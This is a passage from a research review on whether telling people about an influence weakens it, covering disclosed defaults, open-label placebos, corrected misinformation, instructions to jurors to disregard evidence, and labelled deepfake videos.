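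The researchers had already checked an answer to each question. For a random half of the participants, the checked answers were to decline treatment in favor of comfort, and for the others they were to accept treatment to prolong life. To change an answer, a participant had to check a different one and initial it.

Before filling in the first form, some participants read that the study was about defaults, which take effect if people do nothing, and that different groups would find opposite answers already checked. The others read the same explanation after finishing that form. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing checked.

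| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, life-prolonging default | Gap | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points | – |
| Before the first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points | 0.57 |
| After the first form, answering again on a blank one | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points | 0.66 |

The disclosure seems to have removed a little under half of the default's effect. The estimate is uncertain, and Loewenstein and colleagues say only that the disclosure "may have weakened" the default. Most of the change came from people whose form favored prolonging life, who were 11 percentage points more likely to choose comfort if they read the explanation first. When the form asked about their overall goal, more than three-quarters of participants in every group chose comfort, whichever answer was already checked. Perhaps the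 explanation led some people to compare the checked answers with a preference they already had.

This was a hard test of the default because participants knew that other people had received the opposite one, so they had no reason to think a doctor or anyone else was recommending the answers on their form.

### Disclosing what the landlord wants

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments with fuller disclosures. In most of them, people learned about the technique and its purpose as well as the default itself. In one, 779 people imagined renting an apartment with 14 possible upgrades, each of which affected the rent. Some had to opt in to the upgrades and others had to opt out. Half also read that people accept more upgrades when they have to opt out, and that the landlord had picked the format with this in mind.

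People kept 8.8 upgrades on average when the apartment came with them, and added 4.5 when it didn't. The disclosure did not change that gap. It did make people choose fewer luxury upgrades, such as brushed-steel appliances (4.9 with the disclosure and 6.1 without it), but the drop was about the same whether they had to opt in or opt out. Steffel and colleagues think people were resisting what they had learned the landlord wanted.

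In another experiment, the landlord said openly that he wanted a tax break and some money back. The default influenced people's choice of upgrades as strongly when he explained his motives before they chose as when he explained them afterwards. People who heard his motives first rated him as more ethical (5.0 against 4.4 on a 7-point scale) and were more willing to deal with him again.

A test with real drinks gave a similar result. Researchers offered free hot chocolate at a university, either with or without whipped cream unless people asked otherwise. Without a disclosure, 100% of people took the cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With a sign explaining the default and the reason for it, the figures were 90% and 2%, so 94% of the default's effect remained. Hardly anyone switched in any group, so this experiment provides little evidence about what disclosure does.

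Steffel and colleagues combined the four experiments with usable data and estimated the standardized effect of a default at 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without it. The difference was not significant, and the remaining share is about 1.1. The default had less effect when participants read the disclosure and then wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. It shifted their choices by 2.4 upgrades, compared with 4.4 among people who only read the disclosure. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing did not reduce the default's effect.

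### What the pooled studies show

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones, covering 117 effects and 15,855 people. On average, disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than undisclosed ones (g = 0.12, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no clear effect on outcomes such as people's intentions or opinion of the nudge. Bruns and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support Bovens's claim.

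The evidence casts doubt on the idea that disclosure makes nudges much less effective, but it is much weaker support for the idea that disclosure helps. The small advantage of disclosure disappears in the studies that included a group with no nudge, which best measure how much of a nudge's effect remains after disclosure. Two corrections for missing small studies lower the estimate to just below zero (−0.09 and −0.04), while a third raises it to 0.40. Preregistered tests, in which researchers fix their analysis in advance, averaged 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

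Some of the advantage may come from unusual disclosures. In several studies, the researchers preselected an option that helped their research and told participants so. Participants may have kept it as a favor, so the results are weak evidence of how people react when they learn that a shop has preselected the expensive delivery.

The studies also cover a narrow range of situations. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, or 88%, so the analysis can't show what disclosing a frame does. Only two studies took place in the field, both on food, and disclosure made practically no difference in them (g = 0.02). A few research teams supplied much of the data. Yavor Paunov, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, led four of the 23 publications, and Patrik Michaelsen led three. Loewenstein's experiment, in which disclosure did appear to weaken the default, is not among the 23.

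An earlier review by Bruns and Paunov found similar results. Bruns writes on a University of Pennsylvania website that disclosure made nudges more effective in 38% of 87 tests and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the only kind of disclosure that clearly increased its effect. One would expect the opposite if defaults depended on people not understanding them. Many of the experiments were small, though, so they may have missed a difference.

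If the correction that gives −0.04 is right, the loss could plausibly be as large as 0.13, since the interval reaches down to −0.13. A loss of that size would still leave about nine-tenths of the effect of a default as strong as those in Steffel's experiments. Loewenstein's result suggests that disclosure can remove more of the effect when the default is random and the decision matters to people.

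### Why a disclosed default can still work

Unlike Wilson's students with their random ID numbers, a person who learns about a default knows which option it favors and can undo it by checking another box. If she keeps the default, it is probably not because she can't work out how to correct for it.

People may treat a default as a recommendation. They often assume that whoever set it thinks it is the best choice for most people, and disclosing its purpose can strengthen that impression. If a company tells an employee that it enrolls everyone in the pension plan because most people save too little, it gives her a reason to stay in.

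Accepting the default also saves effort, and knowing this doesn't make the other options less work. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because Loewenstein's second form had nothing checked, so every answer took the same work, and the first default still had an effect. The participants may have wanted to be consistent, or they may not have wanted to think it through again.

Steffel and colleagues favor another explanation. They think people treat the default as the point of comparison, so they consider reasons to keep it before reasons to change, and the earlier reasons carry more weight. Disclosure doesn't change that order. In their last experiment, people who wrote down their reasons before choosing listed a more balanced set of reasons than people who did so afterwards, and the default affected them less. Their explanation resembles the selective accessibility account of anchoring.

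Being open about a default can make people more willing to accept it. In one online experiment, researchers preselected a study length for participants and explained why. The share who kept that length was about 20 percentage points higher when the researchers said they were explaining it voluntarily than when they said the law required them to. The experiment had only 163 people in three groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

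Disclosure can also provoke resistance, as Bovens expected, when the default goes against what people want. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reports that people were more interested in learning how to document their wishes for end-of-life care when the disclosed default conflicted with their preference, apparently because they felt their freedom was being limited. The evidence is weak (p = 0.043), but this is the situation where resistance would be most useful.

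### Is it a mistake to keep the default?

Whether someone who keeps a disclosed default has been manipulated depends on her reasons. An employee who stays in the pension plan because she trusts her company's judgment is using the disclosure as evidence that the plan is a good choice, and someone who takes the whipped cream because she has no strong preference has lost nothing. Awareness hasn't failed in either case, even though nearly all of the default's effect would remain.

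These defenses don't fit Loewenstein's experiment so well. The researchers assigned the defaults at random and told participants this, so the checked answers contained no advice. A preference about ventilators should not depend on which form a person got. But between a fifth and three-tenths of the answers left the decision to someone else, so many participants may not have had a firm view for the default to distort. Nobody asked them whether the default should have influenced them. Frisch asked her students that question about the two descriptions of the disease, and it would help here too.

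The self-interested landlord is a clearer case, because people who knew that he had set the default for his own benefit had no reason to take it as advice. They still ended up paying for about twice as many upgrades as people who had to opt in. In the similar experiment where people made notes first, the default lost almost half of its effect. The part that disappeared is the most likely to have been a mistake, because it went away once people considered both options. The rest could be due to convenience, indifference or a bias that the notes didn't correct, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

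## Placebos that patients know are placebos

Someone who is told about a default and keeps it may have a good reason to do so. It is harder to see why a pill should help a patient who knows it contains no active drug.

A placebo is an inert substance or procedure, such as a sugar pill, a saline injection or a sham operation, given in place of a treatment. Patients often feel better after one, but many would have improved anyway, because symptoms come and go and people tend to seek help when theirs are at their worst. Attention from doctors and researchers may also help. The placebo effect is the additional improvement caused by the placebo itself, so measuring it requires a comparison with similar patients who don't take one.

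Doctors long assumed that the placebo effect depended on deception. *Patients’ experiences treated with open-label placebo versus double-blind placebo* (Haas, Ongaro and colleagues, 2022) quotes Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist who helped found placebo research, as writing that a placebo works only "as long as it is not detected as a placebo". On this view, patients get relief because they believe they are taking a drug, so telling them the truth should end it. Doctors therefore had to choose between being honest and using a cheap treatment that could help. In one American survey, about half of internists and rheumatologists said they prescribed medicines purely for their placebo effect.

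In 1965 Lee Park and Lino Covi gave psychiatric outpatients sugar pills and told them what the pills were. The patients improved, but the study had no comparison group, and researchers largely dropped the subject for four decades.

### A bottle labeled "placebo pills"

Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues revived interest in openly labelled placebos with their 2010 trial, *Placebos without Deception*. They recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits, partly through advertisements for a "novel mind-body management study".

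Each patient first met a doctor or nurse practitioner, who explained that the pills were inert, like sugar pills. The practitioner then spent about fifteen minutes explaining that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond to a pill automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is critical. Patients learned which group they were in only after this talk. For three weeks, 37 of them took two capsules twice a day from a bottle labeled "placebo pills", while the other 43 took none. Both groups had the same appointments and could continue their usual medicines.

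| After three weeks | Placebo pills | No pills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Had adequate relief in the past week | 59% | 35% |
| Fall in symptom severity (0 to 500 scale) | 92 | 46 |
| Gain in quality of life (0 to 100 scale) | 11.4 | 5.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not (p = 0.08). Patients started at around 300 on the severity scale, where a fall of 50 points counts as a meaningful improvement.

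Most of them had understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 16 wrote sugar, flour or calcium and six wrote "nothing". Only one suspected a test medication.

Kaptchuk and colleagues call their trial a proof of principle, since it was small and short and may have attracted people already drawn to mind-body treatments. Because the trial had no group of deceived patients, it could show that an open-label placebo worked better than no treatment, but not how much of the usual placebo effect remained after disclosure.

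### Open and blinded placebos side by side

The same research group made that comparison in *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome* (2021), a six-week trial with 262 patients. Symptom severity fell by 90.6 points in patients who knew they had a placebo, by 100.3 in patients who took one blind, and by 52.3 in patients who took no pills. Subtracting the improvement without pills leaves 38.3 points for the known placebo and 48.0 for the blind one, so the remaining share is about 0.8.

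The open and blinded placebo groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.485). But that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference that ranges from roughly 17 points in favor of the open placebo to 37 points in favor of the blinded one, and 37 points would be most of the placebo effect.

The blinded patients knew their pills might contain either peppermint oil or a placebo, so the trial compared patients who knew they were taking a placebo with patients who knew only that they might be. Patients who believed they were taking a real drug might have improved more.

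Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023) make a rougher comparison in *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population*. They estimate the effect in patients at 0.76 standard deviations for deceptive placebos and 0.46 for open-label pills, so the open-label effect is about 60% as large. However, only two of their trials with patients included a deceived group.

### The pooled evidence

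Several reviews have combined trials of open-label placebos. *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials* (von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials on conditions such as back pain, hay fever, depression and cancer-related fatigue. *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) covered people without a diagnosed illness, mostly in experiments that induced states such as pain, itch or sadness. Buergler and colleagues used network meta-analysis, which can compare two treatments that have never been tested against each other if both have been tested against a third. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review, with 4,648 participants. *A systematic review and meta analysis of open label placebo effects* (Borg, Gedin and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on chronic back and knee pain.

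The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Review | Trials pooled | Mainly self-reported outcomes | Objective outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Wernsdorff and colleagues | 11, patients | 0.72 (0.39 to 1.05) | – |
| Spille and colleagues | 17, non-clinical | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.58) | −0.02 (−0.25 to 0.21) |
| Buergler and colleagues | 25, mostly patients | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) for pills against no treatment | – |
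| Fendel and colleagues | 60, both | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Borg and colleagues | 5, chronic pain | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.63) for pain, 0.40 (0.19 to 0.60) for function | No significant difference in four trials, not pooled |

The estimates for patients have shrunk as trials have accumulated. An early review of five trials put the effect at 0.88, and Fendel and colleagues now put it at 0.47. They suspect researchers published the successful trials first. Von Wernsdorff's estimate also falls, from 0.72 to 0.49, without the trials most at risk of bias.

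Fendel and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.35 across all 60 trials and every kind of outcome, or 0.28 after correcting for unpublished studies. An effect of 0.35 means about 64% of people who took an open-label placebo did better than the average person who didn't. The effect was smaller in non-clinical samples (0.29) than in patients. Patients have more to gain, and they took their placebos for an average of 23.5 days, compared with 5.5 in non-clinical samples.

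Open-label placebos reliably change how people report their health, but there is little evidence that they change objective measures such as blood pressure, heart rate, reaction time and the speed of wound healing. Borg and colleagues found that people with chronic pain said they could do more after taking the pills, but none of eight physical tests, such as walking quickly or getting up from a chair, showed a significant benefit.

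The objective effect could still be above zero, because Fendel's interval for it reaches 0.29. Most of the objective measurements also come from healthy volunteers, whose blood pressure or heart rate may have had little room to improve, and only five come from trials with patients. Deceptive placebos show a similar gap, with an effect of 0.26 on what patients report and 0.13 on what observers rate, so disclosure is probably not the main cause of the gap.

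*Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a trial published after these reviews, shows the same pattern within one group of patients. It assigned 120 patients to three months of either open-label placebos plus their usual care or usual care alone. At the end, patients on the placebos had a median of 6 headache days a month and the others had 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 47% of the placebo group said they had improved, compared with 24% of the others, and the placebo group also reported being less disabled by pain. Although they knew the tablets were inert, eight of the 58 patients on the placebos blamed medication for symptoms such as a dry mouth or dizziness, compared with one of the 62 others.

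Two newer trials did find an objective effect. Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge (2026), in *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress*, gave open-label placebos to some of 134 students during the four weeks before an oral exam. Cortisol, a stress hormone, builds up in hair as it grows, and the students who took the placebos had less of it and reported less distress than the control group. The same researchers repeated the result with 202 students in *Dispositional optimism and open‐label placebo responses in hair cortisol concentrations* (2026). However, a pilot study of 47 children having blood drawn, *The effect of open-label placebo on anxiety, cortisol, and pain levels*, found no effect on cortisol in their saliva, pain or anxiety. The children drank a placebo juice only once, so the study is weak evidence about taking pills for a month, but the hair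 result needs confirmation from another team.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Among 89 participants followed up three years after one back pain trial, pain and disability did not differ between the groups. Participants had taken the capsules for only three weeks, and the control group had been offered the same capsules afterwards, so this was a weak test of lasting benefit.

### How an inert pill might help someone who knows

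Researchers have several explanations, and *Placebos as a Source of Agency*, a review of the subject, describes the mechanism as unclear.

The simplest explanation is that a patient can accept that a pill contains no drug and still expect taking it to help, especially if a doctor has just told her that placebos work. Beecher had assumed that a patient who knew the truth would have no reason to expect relief.

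Conditioning could work without any such belief. Most people have often swallowed a pill and then felt better, so swallowing one may set off part of the same response. This would explain why practitioners mention Pavlov's dogs. It also suggests that pairing the placebo with a real drug first should strengthen the effect. Buergler and colleagues put the effect of open-label pills at 0.89 in trials that included such pairing and 0.46 in those that did not, but the higher figure rests on very few trials and its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.76.

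Ted Kaptchuk gives more weight to the ritual. Borg and colleagues quote his view that placebo effects come primarily from "what you do", and that what a patient thinks matters less or not at all. Kleine‐Borgmann, Schmidt and Bingel (2026), in *Beyond concealment*, similarly suggest that taking pills in an empathic and credible medical setting changes how patients judge and control their symptoms. One patient in Haas's interviews said that having to remember the pills made them pay more attention to how they felt. Ritual could help explain why weeks of treatment in a clinic do more than a single dose in a laboratory.

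Another explanation is that pain and discomfort depend partly on how the brain combines uncertain signals from the body with its own predictions. On this account, a treatment shifts those predictions toward relief, possibly even while the patient consciously doubts the treatment.

Patients may also be unsure that an open placebo won't work. Kaptchuk's team encouraged patients to suspend their disbelief and told them that they didn't need a positive attitude. Haas and colleagues interviewed 25 patients from the trial that compared open and blinded placebos, 11 of whom had taken the open one. Those 11 spoke of hope and curiosity, as the blinded patients did, but with many more "maybes". One recalled, "I didn’t think that it definitely would work or that it definitely wouldn’t."

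The open-label patients were also less likely to credit the pills for any improvement. Their descriptions of their progress did not match the symptom scores they had given during the trial, while those of the blinded patients did. With so few interviews this is only suggestive, but it fits the difficulty people have in seeing how an influence has affected them.

### Participants who know, and controls who get nothing

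As von Wernsdorff and colleagues summarize it, *Open-label placebo clinical trials* (Blease, Bernstein and Locher, 2019) raised three problems with these trials, concerning the lack of blinding, the choice of control group and the instructions that come with the pill.

Patients who take an open-label placebo know they are in the treatment group. After three weeks of taking capsules from a kind and attentive doctor, some may, out of politeness, say they feel better. That would produce an effect on questionnaires but not on physical tests, which is roughly what the reviews found. Nobody can rule this out when the outcome is the patient's own report.

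Reviewers disagree about how severely to mark the trials down for this. The standard tool for judging bias would rate every trial with self-reported outcomes as high risk. Fendel's and Buergler's teams overrode that rule because it would have kept them from telling better trials from worse ones. Borg and colleagues applied it and rated all the self-reported results in their review as high risk.

The choice of control group could also inflate the effect. Of the 63 comparisons in Fendel's review, 41 were with people who received no treatment. In Kaptchuk's trial, the untreated group had just heard a talk on the power of placebos and then found out that they wouldn't get any. If disappointment made them feel worse, the pills would look more effective than they were. When asked, 9 of 38 said they had been at least a little disappointed.

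Usual care ought to be a fairer comparison, but the reviews disagree on how open-label pills perform against it. Buergler and colleagues found no significant advantage for the pills (an effect of 0.16, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.80), while Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.50 in six comparisons.

A better control is the covert placebo. Everyone gets the same cream or nasal spray, but the control group hears a technical reason for it that is unrelated to feeling better. These participants don't think they are missing a treatment, so they have no reason to be disappointed. Fendel and colleagues still found an effect of 0.50 in seven such comparisons, which suggests that disappointment doesn't fully explain the benefit of open placebos. But the open-placebo group knew what the researchers hoped for, so they may have reported improvement out of politeness.

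### Taking away the promise

Patients are usually told that the pill is inert and that taking it will probably help. In *Open-label versus double-blind placebo treatment in irritable bowel syndrome*, the protocol for the trial with the blinded group, clinicians were to tell patients that people on placebos often improve nearly as much as people on medication. An effect after such a talk does not show what patients would feel if they were told only that the pill was inert.

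To test whether patients need to hear why placebos might work, researchers have to tell some of them only that their pills are placebos. Frey Nascimento, Gaab and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of open-label placebos for premenstrual syndrome*, did this with 150 women in Switzerland. Two groups took pills that they knew were placebos, but only one group got the explanation. A third group continued with usual care. Only the pills given with the explanation reduced the intensity of symptoms more than usual care did.

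The results for how much symptoms interfered with the women's lives were just as clear. Medtalks' *Effectiveness and Safety of Open-Label Placebos in Treating Premenstrual Syndrome* reports that by the third menstrual cycle, the explained placebo was better than usual care by 0.55 standard deviations, and the unexplained one by 0.06. BMJ Group's *Premenstrual syndrome (PMS) symptoms eased after taking open-label placebos* (2025) points out that the results are limited by being self-reported. Women who had heard the explanation also had a better idea of what the researchers hoped to see.

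In Buergler's analysis, patients who took open-label placebos without an attempt to raise their expectations did 0.49 standard deviations worse than patients who took placebo pills and were encouraged to expect a benefit. In two experiments with skin creams, healthy volunteers who got an open-label placebo without that encouragement did worse than people who got no treatment. Buergler and colleagues suggest that people who simply hear "this is a placebo" may be disappointed or feel that nobody takes them seriously. In a fibromyalgia trial described in *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings*, pain fell over time in patients who received positive instructions with their open-label placebo and rose in those who received neutral ones.

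It is not settled whether persuasive instructions make open-label placebos work better. Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 with such instructions and 0.11 without them, but the second figure comes from only eight comparisons, and the difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.14). *Open-Label Placebo Treatment for Acute Postoperative Pain (OLP-POP Study)* lists evidence on both sides, including a trial in which hay fever symptoms improved about as much without an explanation as with one. That trial had only 13 people in each placebo group.

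In another study, 66 migraine patients took pills from an envelope marked "placebo", with no instruction except when to take them, and did better than when they took nothing. But they also treated other attacks with a real migraine drug during the study, so they had a recent experience of relief to draw on.

The trials therefore suggest that telling patients a pill is inert does not remove its effect on how they say they feel, as long as the same message gives them a reason to expect relief. Without that reason, the effect is small or absent in most of the trials that tested this.

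This makes open-label placebos a poor guide to what a warning can do. Wilson's students read that a number might distort their answers and that they should guard against it. A comparable warning would tell a patient that the pill is inert and that she should discount any relief she feels, but the usual script asks her to let the pill work. An employer that explains why it enrolls everyone in the pension plan is doing something similar to the usual script. If a disclosed influence survives a message of this kind, the message itself may help sustain it.

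## Information people have been told is false or must be ignored

A newspaper that corrects a story, or a judge who tells a jury to ignore what a witness said, wants people to reason as if they had never heard the information. This should be easier than following Wilson's warnings about anchoring, because a reader who learns that a claim is false knows which claim to leave out, while Wilson's students could not tell how far an ID number had moved their guesses.

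### The warehouse fire

Psychologists usually study this with an invented news story. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard method. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an event, one after another. An early statement suggests what caused the event, and a later one withdraws that explanation. Participants then answer open-ended questions about what happened and why.

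In the best-known version, published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, participants read about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions volatile materials carelessly stored in a closet, and a later one says the closet was empty. Participants remembered the correction, but many still wrote that the volatile materials made the fire so intense, or that the insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence. Johnson and Seifert called this the continued influence effect, meaning that information keeps influencing people after they learn and accept that it is false.

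To measure how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected, researchers compare people who read the claim and its correction with people who read only the claim and people who never read it (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*). Those who read the correction usually rely on the claim less than those who read only the claim, but more than those who never read it.

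The effect also appears with new stories. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports an experiment in which people kept relying on a stated cause after it was retracted, though less when the correction reminded them of the original claim. This is evidence against the concern that repeating a false claim to correct it makes people believe it more.

The effect is less reliable when the false claim is about a person's character. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were trivial, such as that he likes to sing in his car, but one said that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. Across three experiments, the evidence for continued influence was mixed, even though the list included a statement that fitted the false claim, such as that John and his wife had met with a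 marriage therapist. This may be because participants were forming an impression of a man rather than working out what had caused an event.

### A gap in the story, or a failure to remember

One explanation of the continued influence effect, the model-updating account, is that people reading about an event build a mental model that links causes to consequences. If a retraction removes the cause, the model is incomplete. People dislike incomplete explanations, so they keep the old cause in the model even though they know it is wrong. This explains why a correction works better when it supplies another cause, such as evidence that arson was the cause of a fire.

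According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and its retraction. When asked about the fire, they recall the claim automatically, but remembering the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. This account fits evidence that the effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well. Both accounts could be true.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down after dead fish turned up in the water. The report first said that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that there was no evidence against the company. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Half of the participants learned about the source just before reading its statement, and the others learned about it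 just afterward, but still long before the final questions.

Participants who knew the source in advance relied more on the accusation when a journalist had made it, and less when a journalist had retracted it. For participants who learned about the source afterward, its credibility made no difference. If continued influence arises when people search their memories, the timing should not have mattered much, because both groups had the information by the time they answered.

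Hey and colleagues also asked participants how they understood the situation after the accusation and again after the retraction. These answers accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. The results favor the model-updating account, although it could not explain all of them. They also suggest that a disclosure about a source should come at the start of an article, because readers who learn at the end that the source was unreliable have already formed an understanding of the event.

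### Warning readers about the effect itself

In the warehouse experiment, participants learned that a claim was false, but not that people tend to keep using claims they know are false. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether warning people about this tendency would help. In their first experiment, 125 students read 14 statements about a minibus accident. The fourth said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. For all but one group, the eleventh said that they were not elderly.

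Before the story, some students read a general warning that news reports aren't always fact-checked. Others read a specific warning that described the continued influence effect and gave two examples. A fifth group got no warning, but its retraction added that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party. After a 15-minute distraction, the researchers counted how often each student's answers relied on the passengers being old, for instance by saying they were too frail to climb out of the bus.

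| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers | Share of the uncorrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 | – |
| Retraction only | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| General warning and retraction | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Specific warning and retraction | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Retraction naming the hockey players | 2.22 | 0.44 |

The shares are based on the assumption that students who never read about elderly passengers would not refer to them. That was true in a second experiment, where a group that read about young hockey players from the start made no such references.

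With only 25 students per group, the drop from 5.06 to 4.04 could be due to chance, so the general warning was not clearly better than the retraction alone. The specific warning was clearly better, halving the influence that remained after the retraction. Students who read it remembered the other details of the accident just as well and wrote about as much.

In the second experiment, 42 students were given both the specific warning and the explanation that the passengers were hockey players. They referred to elderly passengers an average of 1.04 times, compared with 4.64 among students who had read the warning but no retraction, so about a fifth of the effect remained. Seventeen of the 42 still mentioned elderly passengers at least once. The researchers asked 17 students from this group whether they had believed the correction. The ten who had believed it referred to elderly passengers about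 as often as the seven who had doubts (1.30 and 1.29 times on average). These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that accepting a correction isn't enough to make people stop using the claim.

Ecker and colleagues think the specific warning helped students mark the claim as outdated when they reached the retraction, and made them check their memories more carefully when they answered. Such a warning is hard to use outside a laboratory, because few people who are about to read the news have just been taught how corrections fail.

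### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

Courts depend on people's ability to ignore information. When a jury hears something that the rules of evidence exclude, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it, and the trial goes on. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) traces the presumption that American jurors follow such instructions back to 1880. It is a lesson for trial lawyers, adapted from a legal brief against relying on these instructions. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson called the idea that instructions can overcome prejudice an "unmitigated fiction". In 1968 the Supreme Court made an exception for confessions by a codefendant who doesn't testify, because it thought jurors were too likely to use them.

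*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, even when jurors were told to ignore it. The remaining effect was small but consistent, whether the evidence favored the prosecution or the defense. A lawyer's objection made evidence more influential if the judge then allowed the evidence.

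Instructions to ignore information can also backfire. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago found that mock jurors awarded more money when the judge told them to ignore the fact that the defendant was insured than when nobody objected to the mention of insurance. A Michigan appeals court excused a defense lawyer for not objecting to an inadmissible remark, reasoning that an instruction to ignore it would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

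A more recent experiment shows how much influence can remain. In *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2026) asked 1,432 Americans to judge fictional criminal cases. In the main case, Jason Wells was accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe, and the evidence was deliberately balanced. Some participants also heard about an illegal wiretap in which Wells admitted the theft.

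The odds in the 2024 working-paper version imply that 56% of participants convicted Wells without hearing the wiretapped confession and 94% did after hearing it. When the judge simply told jurors to disregard the confession, 82% convicted him, so about 70% of the confession's effect remained. Explaining that the wiretap had violated his constitutional rights did no better. About half of the effect remained when the judge admitted that ignoring the confession would be difficult and asked jurors to make an effort, and also when the researchers offered jurors 50 cents for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard it. Only 88 people heard each instruction, so the differences between the instructions could be due to chance, but all four groups convicted Wells significantly more often than people who had not heard the confession.

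Engel and colleagues had originally planned to study prior convictions, which American courts usually keep from juries. In repeated versions of the study, hearing about a criminal record did not make participants more likely to convict, so the judge's instructions had no bias to remove. When the judge asked participants to try to ignore the record, their odds of convicting were about half those of participants who had heard nothing about it, although this difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. This may be another case of people correcting for a bias they didn't have, as Petty's attentive readers did.

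Some jurors may be able to ignore a wiretapped confession but not want to. The confession is probably true, and a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty may care more about reaching the right verdict than about how the police got it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara, 2024) describes an experiment by other researchers that supports this. Mock jurors convicted more often when the judge excluded a wiretap because it was illegal than when the judge excluded it because it was unreliable. Steblay and colleagues similarly found that instructions to ignore evidence favoring the prosecution worked less well when judges gave no reason or said only that the evidence was illegally obtained.

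Sandberg and colleagues therefore tried to give mock jurors better reasons to ignore inadmissible evidence. They raised suspicion about why a lawyer had introduced it, gave a substantive reason to ignore it, asked jurors to commit to ignoring such evidence, and asked them to advise future jurors on how to do so. Jurors who received all four treatments convicted less often than the comparison groups, including one that had never heard the evidence, so the combination may have made some jurors too lenient.

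### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Viewers have a better reason to ignore a deepfake than an illegal wiretap, because the wiretap can still contain the truth. A deepfake is a realistic video, made or altered with AI, that appears to show someone saying or doing things they did not. If viewers know that a confession is a deepfake, it gives them no evidence about whether the person is guilty.

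Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require people who publish deepfakes to label them. In three preregistered experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfakes still influence viewers who have been warned that the videos are fake. Most earlier studies of deepfake warnings had used a satirical video that was already public, and none had a control group that saw no fake confession, so they could not show how much of a video's influence a warning removed.

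In the first two experiments, participants read about a fictional local official named John Carter and watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admitted to taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed one actor and used software to replace his face with another actor's. The control group watched the original video with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words.

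Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of what deepfakes are. Afterward, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

The first experiment had 175 participants and two conditions. People who had read the warning and watched the deepfake gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The warned group also considered him less suitable for public office. The warning had not neutralized the video, but the experiment could not show whether it had helped, because no group watched the deepfake without a warning.

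The second experiment, with 275 participants, added unwarned groups and a generic warning that told people only to be aware that deepfakes exist. It also tested both warnings on the real footage of the first actor's confession. The control group's average rating was −0.29.

| Average guilt rating | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
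| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, about 37% of the unwarned effect. But the warned group had only 34 people, and their increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Even if the unwarned effect were known exactly, the remaining share could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds.

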